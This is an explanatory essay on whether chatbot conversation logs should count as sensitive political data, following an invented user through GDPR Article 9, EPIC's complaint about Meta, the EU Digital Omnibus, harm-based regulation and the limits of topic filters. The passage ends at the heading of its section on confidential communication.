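# Should chatbot conversation logs be treated as sensitive political data?

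## What chatbots store and what counts as political data

The companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (the providers) usually keep what the user and the chatbot wrote. A conversation log is that record plus the time and the account and device data attached to it. Many logs touch on politics. People ask chatbots to explain a budget or compare parties, and they mention their jobs, faiths and neighbours while asking about something else. Privacy law in Europe and some other countries protects information about political opinions more strongly than most other information. Lawmakers wrote the older rules with membership lists and police files in mind, and how they should apply to chatbot logs is an open question.

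Denise, an invented user, lives in a market town in England, works in a hospital laundry and has a free ChatGPT account. In one week she asks for help with a letter to the council opposing a planned asylum centre, an agenda for her union branch meeting, and a recipe for leek and potato soup.

### From the keyboard to storage

Denise pastes her half-finished letter about a local planning dispute into the chat box and asks for something firmer. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the UK, lists what the company receives besides the letter. Her account includes her name, contact details and date of birth. Her browser sends its type and settings, the date and time, and an IP address, from which OpenAI works out roughly where she is. Her device sends its name, operating system and identifiers. OpenAI therefore receives the letter along with her identity, age and approximate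 location.

The language model that writes the reply is "stateless," as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, meaning that it keeps no trace of the exchange once it has produced its output. The app built around the model stores the data. Before answering, the app may search a database of Denise's earlier exchanges, supplement her request with whatever looks relevant, and run the model through several intermediate steps that never appear on her screen. Many systems probably keep some record of those steps too. Zweifel-Keegan worries that a law covering only "inputs" and "outputs" would miss part of what a provider holds.

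ChatGPT and most of its rivals also give each conversation a short automatic title so that the user can find it in a list. Denise's might read "Objection to asylum centre". She didn't ask for a title, but this trivial feature reduces a page of argument to a topic that software can sort by.

Chatbots may also have a memory, which consists of notes drawn from past conversations for reuse in later ones. When the feature is on, OpenAI may carry over details that a user has shared and suggest new topics based on old ones. A note might read "Denise is campaigning against the asylum centre on Mill Road", and the app could still be sending it to the model a week later, when she asks for a soup recipe. Some apps store these notes as embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find related text quickly. Zweifel-Keegan points out that personal information stored this way can be hard to delete.

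OpenAI monitors content for fraud, illegal activity and other misuse. Its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists several purposes for which authorised staff can open conversations, including user support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving the models. If Denise typed her union agenda into a business account provided by her employer, the account's administrators could read it too. Many people use these tools both personally and for work. In a 2025–26 survey by the UK's science and technology department, DSIT, 83% of generative AI users in the online sample had used it in a personal setting and 54% for work, so at least 37% had done both, though not necessarily on one account.

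A user's text may also help train later models. OpenAI includes users by default but lets them opt out.

Contextual advertising chooses an advertisement based on what is currently on the screen, so a planning solicitor's advertisement could appear beside Denise's letter. Personalised advertising uses stored information about the user, so the same advertisement could appear two days later beside her conversation about soup. The May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists personalising advertisements as a purpose for people on the Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. The June version of the European policy did not list this purpose. OpenAI states that it does not share conversations with advertisers, so an advertiser would not receive Denise's letter even if OpenAI used it to choose which advertisements she sees.

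Retention is how long a provider keeps a log and in what form. Denise's ordinary conversations stay in her account until she deletes them. OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them or has already separated the text from her account and used it to improve its models.

### Stated, inferable and inferred opinions

In arguments about political data in chatbot logs, people often conflate opinions that a user states, opinions that someone could infer, and opinions that a company has inferred and recorded. Denise's week contains clear examples of the first two, and perhaps of the third.

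She writes in her letter that she opposes this asylum centre, but that doesn't necessarily mean she opposes taking in refugees. She might think the site floods, or that a disused barracks is no place to house them. The opinion might not even be hers, since people draft letters for their parents and neighbours, and the log doesn't necessarily show whose views they are.

An inferable opinion is one that a reader or software could work out from the log. Someone might guess from the letter that Denise wants less immigration and votes for a right-wing party, or from the union agenda that she votes for a left-wing one. Either guess could be wrong. The soup gives no useful clue, although a recipe for breaking the Ramadan fast would be a fair clue to religion. What can be inferred depends on the tools as well as the text, so someone with a better model may later infer more from the same log.

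An inferred opinion doesn't exist as data until someone infers it. If a company labels Denise "interested in immigration control", it creates new data about her that may be false, that she never supplied and that she may never see. Memory notes are harder to classify. The note "Denise is campaigning against the asylum centre" only repeats what she wrote, but it stores a remark from one conversation as a lasting fact about her.

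Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. A critic who warns that logs reveal how people vote usually means opinions that could be inferred from the logs, while a company that replies that it builds no political profiles means opinions it has actually inferred, so both can be right. OpenAI's US policy, for example, says the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. If OpenAI keeps to this, it should have no entry for Denise's presumed party, but anyone else who obtains her log can still read it.

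The best evidence on how often people state political opinions to a chatbot outright comes from *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a German study by Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia. In the study, 2,009 chatbot users typed real requests into a chatbot built into a survey, once on a political topic of their choice and once on a topic from a list. About 69% of opening messages were questions, and another 19% were bare keywords such as "Iran Krieg" (Iran war). Statements made up roughly 2% of opening messages on a chosen topic and 5% on a listed one. They became more common later in conversations, reaching 29% from the third follow-up message onward in the free-topic task, but many of those were only "yes" or "thanks".

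That would suggest that stated opinions are rare and that most of what is political in a log has to be inferred, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the study's input box invited people to ask a question, as ChatGPT's own does, and their task was to look something up. Denise wanted a persuasive letter, and a request for one has to include the view the letter should defend. Second, a question can also reveal the writer's views. One of the study's sample prompts asks how likely the AfD, a far-right party, is to win a state election, and adds that the writer plans to move to that state and is worried. A reader could infer the writer's view of the party without a classifier.

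### What the law means by political data

The main legal reference point is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK keeps in its own version. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, so it applies to Denise's whole log, including the messages about soup. Article 9 bars companies from processing special category data unless an exception applies. This category includes data "revealing" someone's political opinions, membership of a trade union, religion, philosophical convictions, race or ethnicity, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health and sex life. Denise's union agenda may therefore qualify even if it reveals nothing about her political opinions. Whether her letter qualifies depends on how broadly "revealing" is interpreted, which the EU's highest court has ruled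 on in other contexts.

The exception that matters most for a commercial chatbot is explicit consent, which requires the person to state clearly and specifically that they agree to a particular use of the data. Continuing to use a service doesn't count. Companies have easier grounds for using ordinary personal data. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user for answering prompts and on its "legitimate interests" for training models, but neither ground is among the exceptions in Article 9. If Denise's letter is ordinary data, OpenAI can therefore train on it until she objects, but if it is special category data, the company needs an Article 9 exception first, which most likely means asking her.

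The GDPR also defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their interests, behaviour or reliability. Running software over Denise's log to estimate how she will vote is profiling, even if the estimate is wrong, but storing her letter is not.

The reasons for giving political opinions special protection are older than computers. Governments have used lists of opponents to decide whom to arrest, dismiss or drive out, and the 1951 Refugee Convention includes political opinion among the grounds of persecution that can make someone a refugee. Employers and landlords have also punished people for their politics, and the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of its rights on the ground of "political or other opinion". Until Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, voters declared their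 choice in public, where employers and landlords could take note. A file that predicts someone's vote accurately enough gives employers and landlords back some of the power over voters that the secret ballot took away. In 1981 the Council of Europe's Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on data protection, required special safeguards for data revealing political opinions, alongside data on racial origin, religion, health, sex life and criminal convictions. EU law has also given data revealing political opinions special protection since its first data protection directive in 1995.

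Politics differs from most other items on such lists because people often want their political opinions known. Denise's finished letter may well appear on the council's website under her name, and Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". But the log also holds her drafts, including anything she decided not to send.

### How many people talk politics with chatbots

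Chatbot use is now common. In the European Commission's Special Eurobarometer, about 40% of EU citizens reported using generative AI tools at least weekly in February and March 2026 (summarised in HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*). In the United States, daily personal use of AI rose from 14% of adults in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

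A minority of US adults use AI for political information, and the measured share depends heavily on the question. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 US adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in the midterm elections, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics in general, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. That is about twice AP-NORC's 21%, but for a much broader activity.

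Survey estimates of how many people in Britain get political information from chatbots have risen. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and elsewhere reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for political information in the week before the 2024 general election. Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026), in *How AI is shaping elections*, found that 20.3% of 2,137 UK adults got political information from chatbots, against 9% in a 2024 study that asked a different sample the same question. The 20.3% may be a little high, because some 93% of the 2026 sample had used a chatbot at least once, which seems high for the whole population. Lepper (2026) reports that in a poll for the think tank Demos around the May 2026 elections, one in five voters had used an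 AI service to find out about those contests. The sample was 2,005 adults (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*), and the question also counted the AI summaries on Google's results pages, which people can read without opening a chatbot.

Far fewer used a chatbot to help decide their vote. Yousefi and colleagues put the share at 4.5%. In Scotland, *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% had done so for the May 2026 parliamentary election, rising to 13% of those aged 16 to 24. It also found that 71% had not used chatbots for the election at all.

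Figures from continental Europe are harder to compare. According to the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, 24% of German chatbot users use them for political information. The study estimates that some 70% of people use chatbots, so this would be about a sixth of the population. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that one in ten people expected to ask AI for election advice, but they may not have done so.

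People at either end of the political spectrum are also more likely than average to use chatbots for news. Across the countries covered in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 16% among those who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right. The institute attributes this partly to their greater interest in news.

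Surveys in Britain and the United States suggest that about a fifth of adults knowingly use AI for political information, and a tenth or fewer use it for help with their vote. These figures probably underestimate how many logs contain something political, because the surveys count only people who went looking for political information. Denise, who wanted help with a letter, an agenda and some soup, could truthfully have answered no.

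### Three ways to class a log

Some would treat Denise's whole log as political data from the start, because nobody can reliably separate the revealing parts from the rest before harm can occur. Others would treat it as ordinary personal data but restrict what companies and campaigns may do with it, especially political profiling and political targeting (using personal data to decide who sees a political message). A third group would protect it as confidential communication, whatever the topic, much as the law protects letters and telephone calls.

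## The case for treating whole logs as political data

Privacy campaigners come closest to wanting whole logs classed as political data, though most want them treated as sensitive in general, with politics as one reason among several. The plainest statement of this position is *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, and 35 other organisations sent to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator. They asked the FTC to declare chatbot conversations "presumptively sensitive", so that protection would apply without anyone having to show that a particular message revealed a political view.

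Neither EPIC nor its European counterparts set the argument out in steps, but put together it goes roughly like this:

1. A log mixes political content with everything else the user talks about.
2. Nobody can reliably separate the political part from the rest.
3. Inferring a political opinion from a log is cheap, and the user can't see it happen.
4. Nobody can take back an opinion once someone else has learned it.
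5. So protection has to begin when the provider collects the text, and it has to cover all of it.

### What EPIC asked the FTC to do

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements and other content. It offered no way to opt out. EPIC and its co-signatories wanted the FTC to investigate the plan, make Meta suspend it in the meantime, and say publicly whether the agency had reviewed Meta's risk assessment. They also wanted the FTC to revive its 2023 proposal to stop Meta making money from minors' data.

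The groups relied on two legal grounds. The first was an order that the FTC secured in 2020 against Facebook, now Meta, which requires the company to assess the privacy risks of every new or modified practice, document its safeguards, and not misrepresent how private users' information is. The second was Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The groups called the plan deceptive because people expect private chats to stay out of advertising unless a company clearly tells them otherwise, and Meta had told them through a blog post and a brief email. They called it unfair because users could not reasonably avoid the harm, which they said included discrimination through profiling and a chilling effect on free expression.

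Neither ground for the complaint depends on what the chats are about. The groups could have made the same complaint if Meta had misled people about what it did with their recipes. The legal argument could succeed without establishing that conversation logs are a special kind of data. EPIC supports that claim with a few sentences and a footnote, and the evidence it cites is mostly about mental health, sex and secrets, with a passing mention of political views.

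Meta says it does not use conversations about political views to choose advertisements. The groups did not address this claim, but their best answer would be that Meta can exclude political conversations only if it can identify them.

### Pulling the politics out of a log

Advertising companies usually build a profile of someone by following them across many websites, but a chatbot can collect the same range of information in one place. Privacy International, a London charity, points out in *From chatbots to adbots* (November 2024) that a single log may cover someone's health, work and favourite films. It may also include context that people would leave out of a search query, as when someone looking for gift ideas might give the names of her children. The charity also thought that people may confide more willingly in a chatbot than in a search engine, but it offered no measurement of this,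 and its examples were depression and divorce rather than politics.

When OpenAI said it had no current interest in putting advertisements in ChatGPT, Privacy International advised readers to be sceptical. OpenAI's US policy now provides for personalised advertising. At the time, Microsoft was already planning an advertising format for its Copilot chatbot that would draw on the whole session rather than just the latest prompt, so a political remark made early on could affect an advertisement shown much later.

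Companies often report that they find it hard to separate sensitive data from the rest, and they tend to offer this as a reason for looser rules. noyb, a Vienna group that brings privacy cases, accepts in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) that they have a point. But noyb and its allies conclude that if a provider can't identify the political data, it should protect all the data. The EU's highest court has taken much the same position on data sets that mix sensitive and ordinary data.

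This is hard to reconcile with the claim that software can easily infer politics, because a provider could use the same software to find the political passages and set them aside. Separation is probably more feasible than campaigners allow, but it is still harder than inference. Someone who wants to guess Denise's politics needs only a few good clues, whereas a filter has to catch nearly all of them. It would catch her letter about the asylum centre but might well miss her question about whether Mill Road floods, from which anyone who knows the dispute could tell which side she is probably on. The provider would also have to search every conversation for politics, which is close to the kind of processing that Article 9 restricts.

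### Guesses the user never sees

Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) writes that "modern discrimination happens through inference" in *Why the Digital Omnibus puts GDPR and ePrivacy at risk*, a paper for the network European Digital Rights (EDRi). Software can guess political beliefs from patterns of behaviour, and a company can act on the guess without asking the person anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a London research body, gives the example of someone whose choice of web pages suggests they support a party they have never publicly backed.

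People may not notice when political data about them is used, as a case from social media shows. In a complaint against X, formerly Twitter, noyb (2023) described a European Commission advertising campaign to win Dutch support for "chat control", a proposed law on scanning private messages. The Commission excluded users in 44 targeting categories. Of these, 36 referred to parties such as the AfD and Sinn Féin, to politicians such as Viktor Orbán and Marine Le Pen, or to terms such as "brexit". Users whom X had placed in one of those categories would not have seen the advertisement, and people rarely complain about an advertisement they haven't seen.

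The Commission did not need those guesses to be right about every user. How accurately software can infer politics from conversations is an empirical question, but in their 2019 article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that accuracy matters less than people suppose. A company may treat someone differently because of an assumption about them, whether or not it is true. If an employer wrongly decides that Denise is a far-right troublemaker, she can still lose a promotion.

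Exposure of a log is permanent, but so is exposure of a medical diagnosis or an affair. A provider can delete a log, but it can't make an employer forget what was in it, and Domínguez de Olazábal adds that removing data from a trained AI model is practically impossible. Political opinions differ in one way that helps the campaigners' case. People change their minds, so an old log may be held against someone who no longer believes what it says.

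### What providers would have to do

Under the GDPR, OpenAI would need Denise's explicit consent, or another Article 9 exception, before it stored her first message, even if that message was about soup. It would have to ask for consent separately from its terms of service and give her a real chance to refuse. It would also have to write a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks and safeguards that the GDPR already requires before large-scale processing of special category data. Campaigners also want short retention periods and strict limits on advertising, though they disagree about how strict. EPIC's letter would allow advertising based on the chats of adults who opt in.

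Neither EPIC's letter nor the legislation EPIC later helped draft resolves a further problem with consent. Denise's union agenda names her colleagues and reveals their union membership as well as her own. She can't give explicit consent for them, and OpenAI has no practical way to ask them. On a strict reading, the company might not be able to store the agenda.

In the United States, EPIC and two other groups have turned similar demands into a model law. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would protect the whole log, whatever its subject. A provider could not sell the log or use it to choose commercial advertisements, whether contextual or personalised. It would need an adult's consent to train on their log, and could not charge more or offer a worse service to people who refused. A government agency would need a wiretap warrant to obtain the log. According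 to Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that co-wrote the bill, legislators introduced it in seven states in the first half of 2026. EPIC (2026) reports that Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in July.

For political data, however, the model bill is weaker than the argument behind it:

- **Storage.** A provider needs no consent to store an adult's log and may keep it for five years, as long as the maximum term of a UK parliament. In the January version, Winters and colleagues had allowed ten.
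- **Profiling.** The January version restricted profiling of users' personality and behaviour. The June version restricts only profiling of their emotions and vulnerabilities, so a provider could probably label Denise a likely right-wing voter. The federal text before the US Congress (2026) keeps the wider wording.
- **Political advertising.** The authors define an advertisement as something that promotes a good, a service or a brand, which arguably leaves out a party or a candidate. Their ban on selling logs might still catch a party that paid to target people by their chats, because they define selling to include making "use of such data" available to someone else.

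### If everything is sensitive

Almost anything can hint at someone's politics, including a postcode, a newspaper subscription or an interest in hunting. If data became sensitive whenever someone could infer a political opinion from them, companies would need explicit consent for nearly everything. People would click through the requests without reading them, and the special category would no longer separate sensitive data from the rest. Denise's letter would get the same protection as her conversation about soup, and that protection might be weak.

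The European Commission came close to writing a version of this objection into law. In November 2025 it was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a trait of a specific person. The stated reason was that the risk is usually not significant when someone can learn the trait only by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction, so the GDPR's ordinary rules are enough.

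noyb replied that people who hide a trait, so that others can only deduce it, are especially in need of protection. Under the draft, someone who told a website about their politics would have had the protection of Article 9, while someone who kept quiet could have lost it if a company worked out their politics anyway. noyb also said that it had hardly ever seen a case in which the data revealed a sensitive trait directly, so the change would have left Article 9 with little to do. One of its examples was the Austrian postal service, which estimated which party people might vote for and sold their addresses for that party's mailings.

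The Commission removed some heavily criticised changes before it published the proposal on 19 November, as noyb's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) acknowledged. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, which analyses the published text, objects to two new exceptions for sensitive data. One would let special category data remain in an AI system if removing them took disproportionate effort. EDRi argues that the legal test would then be whether a company can feasibly remove the data, when it should be whether the company may process them at all. The exception would affect any provider that trains on its users' conversations. The issue was still open in March 2026, when EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise among member states that dropped several of the Commission's other changes.

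Some legal commentators have proposed a compromise in which data count as sensitive only if the company intends to infer the trait, or only if the data reliably indicate it. In one commentator's example, a pizzeria delivers to a drug treatment centre. Its delivery records would become health data only if the pizzeria meant to work out who was ill. Wachter and Mittelstadt reject both tests because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity and skew a decision without anyone intending it, and an unreliable guess can do as much damage as a reliable one.

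Yet they concede much of the objection. They write that "seemingly any data can become sensitive personal data" if someone finds a way to infer a protected trait from it, and they think the distinction between sensitive and ordinary data is a poor basis for rules about collection. They would still require explicit consent to collect sensitive data, but they think the larger problem is what companies infer from data and what they then decide.

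They propose a "right to reasonable inferences", which would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before drawing such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. A company that wanted to label Denise "interested in immigration control" would struggle to show that one letter about one building was reliable evidence for the label.

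The campaigners' reply is a good answer to the leaked draft, because it shows that the law should protect opinions that someone has deduced, but it only partly supports classing whole logs as political. The Austrian postal service had deduced people's opinions and sold the results, so a rule about inferences could have covered it without reclassifying everything it held. Such a rule does much less against a thief who steals the logs, a government that demands them, or a later owner of the company with better software. The most dependable protection against these is for the provider to have already deleted the logs. That is a strong reason to limit how long providers keep any log, including conversations about soup, but a weaker reason to class those conversations as political, since a retention limit works equally well whatever the law calls the data.

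## The case for restricting uses and not the logs themselves

Suppose OpenAI keeps Denise's letter about the asylum centre for a year, and nobody uses it except Denise, who rereads it. People who want to restrict uses would say that she has suffered no political harm yet. Harm begins when someone uses the letter to sort her by her politics, as an advertiser might when choosing an audience or an employer when checking staff. They would have the law forbid those uses, whatever data went into them, and leave storage to the general rules. The GDPR already requires a company to have a purpose for holding even ordinary personal data, to keep the data secure and to keep them no longer than the purpose requires.

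A use rule also works better for Denise's union agenda, which names colleagues who never consented. OpenAI would be allowed to store the agenda, but no one, including OpenAI, would be allowed to compile a list of union members from it.

### Solove's argument from harm

The best-known case for this approach comes from the US privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who calls the special protection of sensitive categories "a dead end" in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He argues that the categories are arbitrary, their borders are blurry, and ordinary data can stand in for sensitive data. Once the law also protects data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact, the categories "can swallow up everything", and most organisations are breaking the law. Solove concludes that nobody can decide how to regulate data by looking only at the data, and that protection should be proportionate to the harm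 and risk of collecting, using and transferring them.

EPIC and its allies start from much the same premise, that almost anything in a log can reveal a person's politics, and conclude that the law should protect the whole log. The right conclusion depends on whether the law can prevent the harm by restricting how logs are used.

Solove's list also includes collection, so his position is broader than "regulate uses only." Because a large store of candid conversations is a risk before anyone misuses it, someone who accepts his argument could still want shorter retention for chatbot logs than for supermarket receipts. A rule based on harm is also harder to apply than a list of sensitive categories. Article 9 is crude, but it lists trade union membership, so a provider doesn't have to estimate how much damage a leaked agenda might do.

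The idea has support from industry. CIPL's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) recommends that lawmakers regulate sensitive uses instead of sensitive categories. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, and its funders include more than 85 member companies. The paper's best legal example is the photograph. A face can identify someone, but Article 9 covers biometric data only when a company processes it to identify a person, so a holiday photo remains ordinary personal data. By the same logic, a log would become political data only when someone processed it to learn a user's politics. The comparison works for opinions that someone would have to infer, but less well for Denise's letter, because anyone who opens it can read what she thinks of the asylum centre.

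CIPL would allow a legal presumption that some data are "likely sensitive", which a company could rebut with a risk assessment. This is close to EPIC's idea of "presumptively sensitive" data, except that CIPL would have the company assess itself.

Some evidence suggests that the public also cares about how data are shared. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey, found that people's views on sharing chatbot conversations varied mainly with conditions such as consent and anonymity. This helps the case for regulating uses, but it is awkward for CIPL, which wants companies to have more ways to process sensitive data without consent.

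### Would a strict Article 9 outlaw language models?

Some lawyers argue that a strict reading of Article 9 is unworkable as well as clumsy. Moerel and Storm point out in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs* that developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, including information about the politics, religion and health of public figures. A model that had learned none of this could not discuss a political speech. Developers can't ask everyone named on the web for explicit consent. The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" doesn't help much either, since much of the information comes from journalists. Kuru (2024), an academic at Tilburg University, where Moerel also teaches, likewise found that this exception seems to cover only a limited pool of data. Moerel and Storm conclude that the strict reading "essentially amounts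 to a ban on LLMs".

Moerel and Storm want model outputs to be treated the way the EU's highest court treated search results in *GC and Others v CNIL*. Search results link to articles that contain sensitive data, and a literal reading of Article 9 would have required Google to vet every page before linking to it. The advocate general, who advises the court, called such vetting "neither possible nor desirable". The court applied the prohibition only once a person asks the search engine to remove a link.

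The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, made a similar argument to the European Commission in March 2026. It added that no filter can find every piece of sensitive data in billions of documents, particularly since the court also counts data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. ICLE argued that without a new exception, developers would have to guarantee perfect filtering or stop training in the EU.

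"Ban" is probably too strong even for web data. Moerel has since described GPT-NL, a Dutch model whose developers use no scraped text and rely on collections that publishers, libraries and public bodies chose to supply. The larger problem is that the argument is about public figures on the web, and Denise is a private person using a chatbot. Moerel and Storm themselves doubt that developers have a legitimate interest in including private people's data at all. OpenAI can also ask Denise for consent, because she is its customer. ICLE says the number of documents makes individual consent impracticable even for a company's own data, but a provider has to ask each user only once and already asks them to accept its terms.

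Moerel writes in the IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* that an opt-out makes sense when a provider trains on its own users' content but not when it scrapes the web. ICLE supported the Digital Omnibus's exception for leftover sensitive data, but Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the member states' May draft excluded anything collected through users' prompts from that exception.

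The search engine case may be more useful to someone defending the everyday running of a chatbot. OpenAI can't know whether Denise will mention politics before she sends a message, and vetting each message first would be the kind of systematic check that the advocate general rejected. OpenAI could avoid vetting messages by asking for explicit consent at the start and offering unsaved chats to people who refuse. A strict reading would therefore make a chatbot harder to run but probably not unlawful, except that nobody has solved the problem of Denise's colleagues.

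### What a blanket classification could hinder

The memory feature would be affected least, because a provider could ask for explicit consent when a user switches it on. People who want a chatbot to remember their campaign would presumably agree.

Abuse detection is harder to base on consent, because someone using a chatbot to write threats to councillors has a strong reason to refuse. CIPL points out that moderators looking for hate speech have to process political opinions and religious beliefs, since hate speech is often about them. Article 9 has an exception for substantial public interest, but it applies only where EU or national law provides a basis. If lawmakers classed whole logs as political data, they would need to write that basis for abuse detection at the same time.

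An auditor can often test a model for political bias without logs, by asking it the same questions about several parties and comparing the answers. Logs matter if the auditor wants to know whether the chatbot treats real users differently according to their politics, which also requires knowing those politics. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to let companies use sensitive data such as this to detect bias in AI systems generally, not just in high-risk ones as before. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls the change sound because companies may use the data only where strictly necessary.

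Researchers can study chatbot use with people's consent, but the results may be lopsided. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories. Of the 212 Indian participants who also donated their search and video histories, 174 were men. Providers hold logs from everyone, and according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), another study of donated conversations, the only descriptions of ChatGPT use across its whole population come from the companies' side. A strict consent rule could end those reports or limit them to volunteers. Classifying logs as sensitive wouldn't necessarily stop the work, because the GDPR has an exception for scientific research (discussed in the IAPP's *AI development and scientific research*), but companies would have to show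 that their analysis counted as science.

Abuse detection is the serious cost here. Consent or an existing exception could deal with most of the rest, at some expense.

### What a topic filter must do

Companies that restrict uses tend to exclude sensitive topics from particular purposes. The chatbot can discuss any topic, but the company filters political conversations out of, for example, the system that chooses advertisements, as Meta says it does.

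Such a filter needs a definition of politics, and it has to detect political content in each conversation and block every copy of it. Blocking Denise's letter achieves little if the advertising system can still read the title "Objection to asylum centre" or the memory note about her campaign.

Ordinary topic labels won't reliably pick out political conversations, because they mostly describe what the user wants done. *ShareChat* (2025), a research collection of conversations from five chatbots, sorts requests into seven broad groups, such as "Writing", "Technical Help" and "Seeking Information", none of which is politics. Denise's letter would presumably go under "Writing", the same label as a wedding speech.

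Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, built something closer to what a provider needs. They asked GPT-4 to look for sensitive topics in 5,000 English conversations, and it marked 0.7% as being about politics or religion. They then checked by hand 20 conversations marked for each topic, and found that the labels they kept were right 87% of the time on average. This measured false alarms, but they did not check how many political conversations GPT-4 had missed, which is the number that matters for a privacy filter. The true share could therefore be well above 0.7%.

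Newer models should do better, but small error rates add up. Suppose a filter catches 95% of political conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, of which 700 are political, it would miss 35 and flag 993 harmless ones. The provider could make the filter more cautious, since false alarms cost it only some advertising revenue, while misses affect individual users. If Denise had 20 political conversations in a year, and the filter had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, there would be a 64% chance that it missed at least one.

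Even a filter that caught every political conversation would let through others that help predict how a person votes. Someone might ask how to clean a hunting rifle, what it costs to repair a church roof, and how far an electric car will go in winter. The filter would correctly pass all three conversations, since none is political. Yet in the United States, owning a rifle and going to church both make a Republican vote more likely, while owning an electric car makes it less likely. Solow-Niederman (2022) argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that people can't anticipate which data need protection, because machine learning finds patterns in data that look irrelevant. The engineer who chooses which topics to filter has the same problem.

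Zaman and Garimella tested this kind of leakage for traits other than politics. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked a language model to guess users' traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The country score is less impressive than it looks, since Brazilians presumably often write in Portuguese. The model also mistook half of the women for men. Still, the remaining messages clearly contained clues to users' traits.

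Adding rifles, churches and cars to the list would run into Solove's objection to lists of sensitive categories again, because a topic filter is itself such a list. A rule more faithful to Solove would ignore topics and forbid the result, such as an audience that a company has selected for its politics. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to treat a gun shop that advertises to people who ask about rifles and so reaches mostly Republicans. A ban on deliberate political sorting would allow the shop's advertisements, but it would also allow those of a campaign that targeted interest in rifles to hide that it was selecting people by party. If the ban covered any advertisement with a politically lopsided audience, it would prohibit a good deal of ordinary advertising.

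### Who can check

A ban on storing logs is easier to check than a ban on some uses of them. Denise can see that OpenAI has stored her letter, because it is in her account, but not whether OpenAI used it to help choose an advertisement. A regulator usually can't see that from outside either.

*Tracking Conversations* (2026) shows how much outsiders can observe about where chatbot data goes. The researchers recorded which other companies' servers 20 chatbots contacted during ordinary sessions, and found analytics services on 17 and advertising services on 12. Meta AI was one of three that contacted no outside company, but this doesn't show that it is private, because Meta runs its own advertising business and has no need to send the data elsewhere. The researchers also saw ChatGPT send analytics data to its own domain, where outsiders can't follow it further. Schoenebeck, Goray and colleagues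 (2024), in *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising*, warn of a similar problem on the wider web, where ending third-party cookies leaves topic-based targeting in place and concentrates the power to make inferences about people in a few large companies.

Supporters of use rules can reply that regulators often police hidden conduct, using audits, access for researchers and penalties large enough to deter cheating. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also set a precedent for supervision inside an AI company. Before Meta trained its models on Europeans' public posts in 2025, the commission got it to simplify its objection form, filter the training data and update its risk assessments, and said it would keep monitoring the company. But these changes followed two years of consultation, and an objection form is much easier to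 inspect than an advertising system that makes millions of choices a day.

Outside researchers can help by running pairs of test accounts that differ only in their political conversations and comparing the advertisements each receives. Donated chat histories are less useful because they contain what the user and the chatbot wrote but don't show what the company did with it. To enforce a use rule properly, an auditor would need the provider's record of which data went into which decision. Few companies will keep such a record in a usable form unless the law requires it, and the record would be another file linking Denise to her letter.

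## The case for protecting logs as confidential communication

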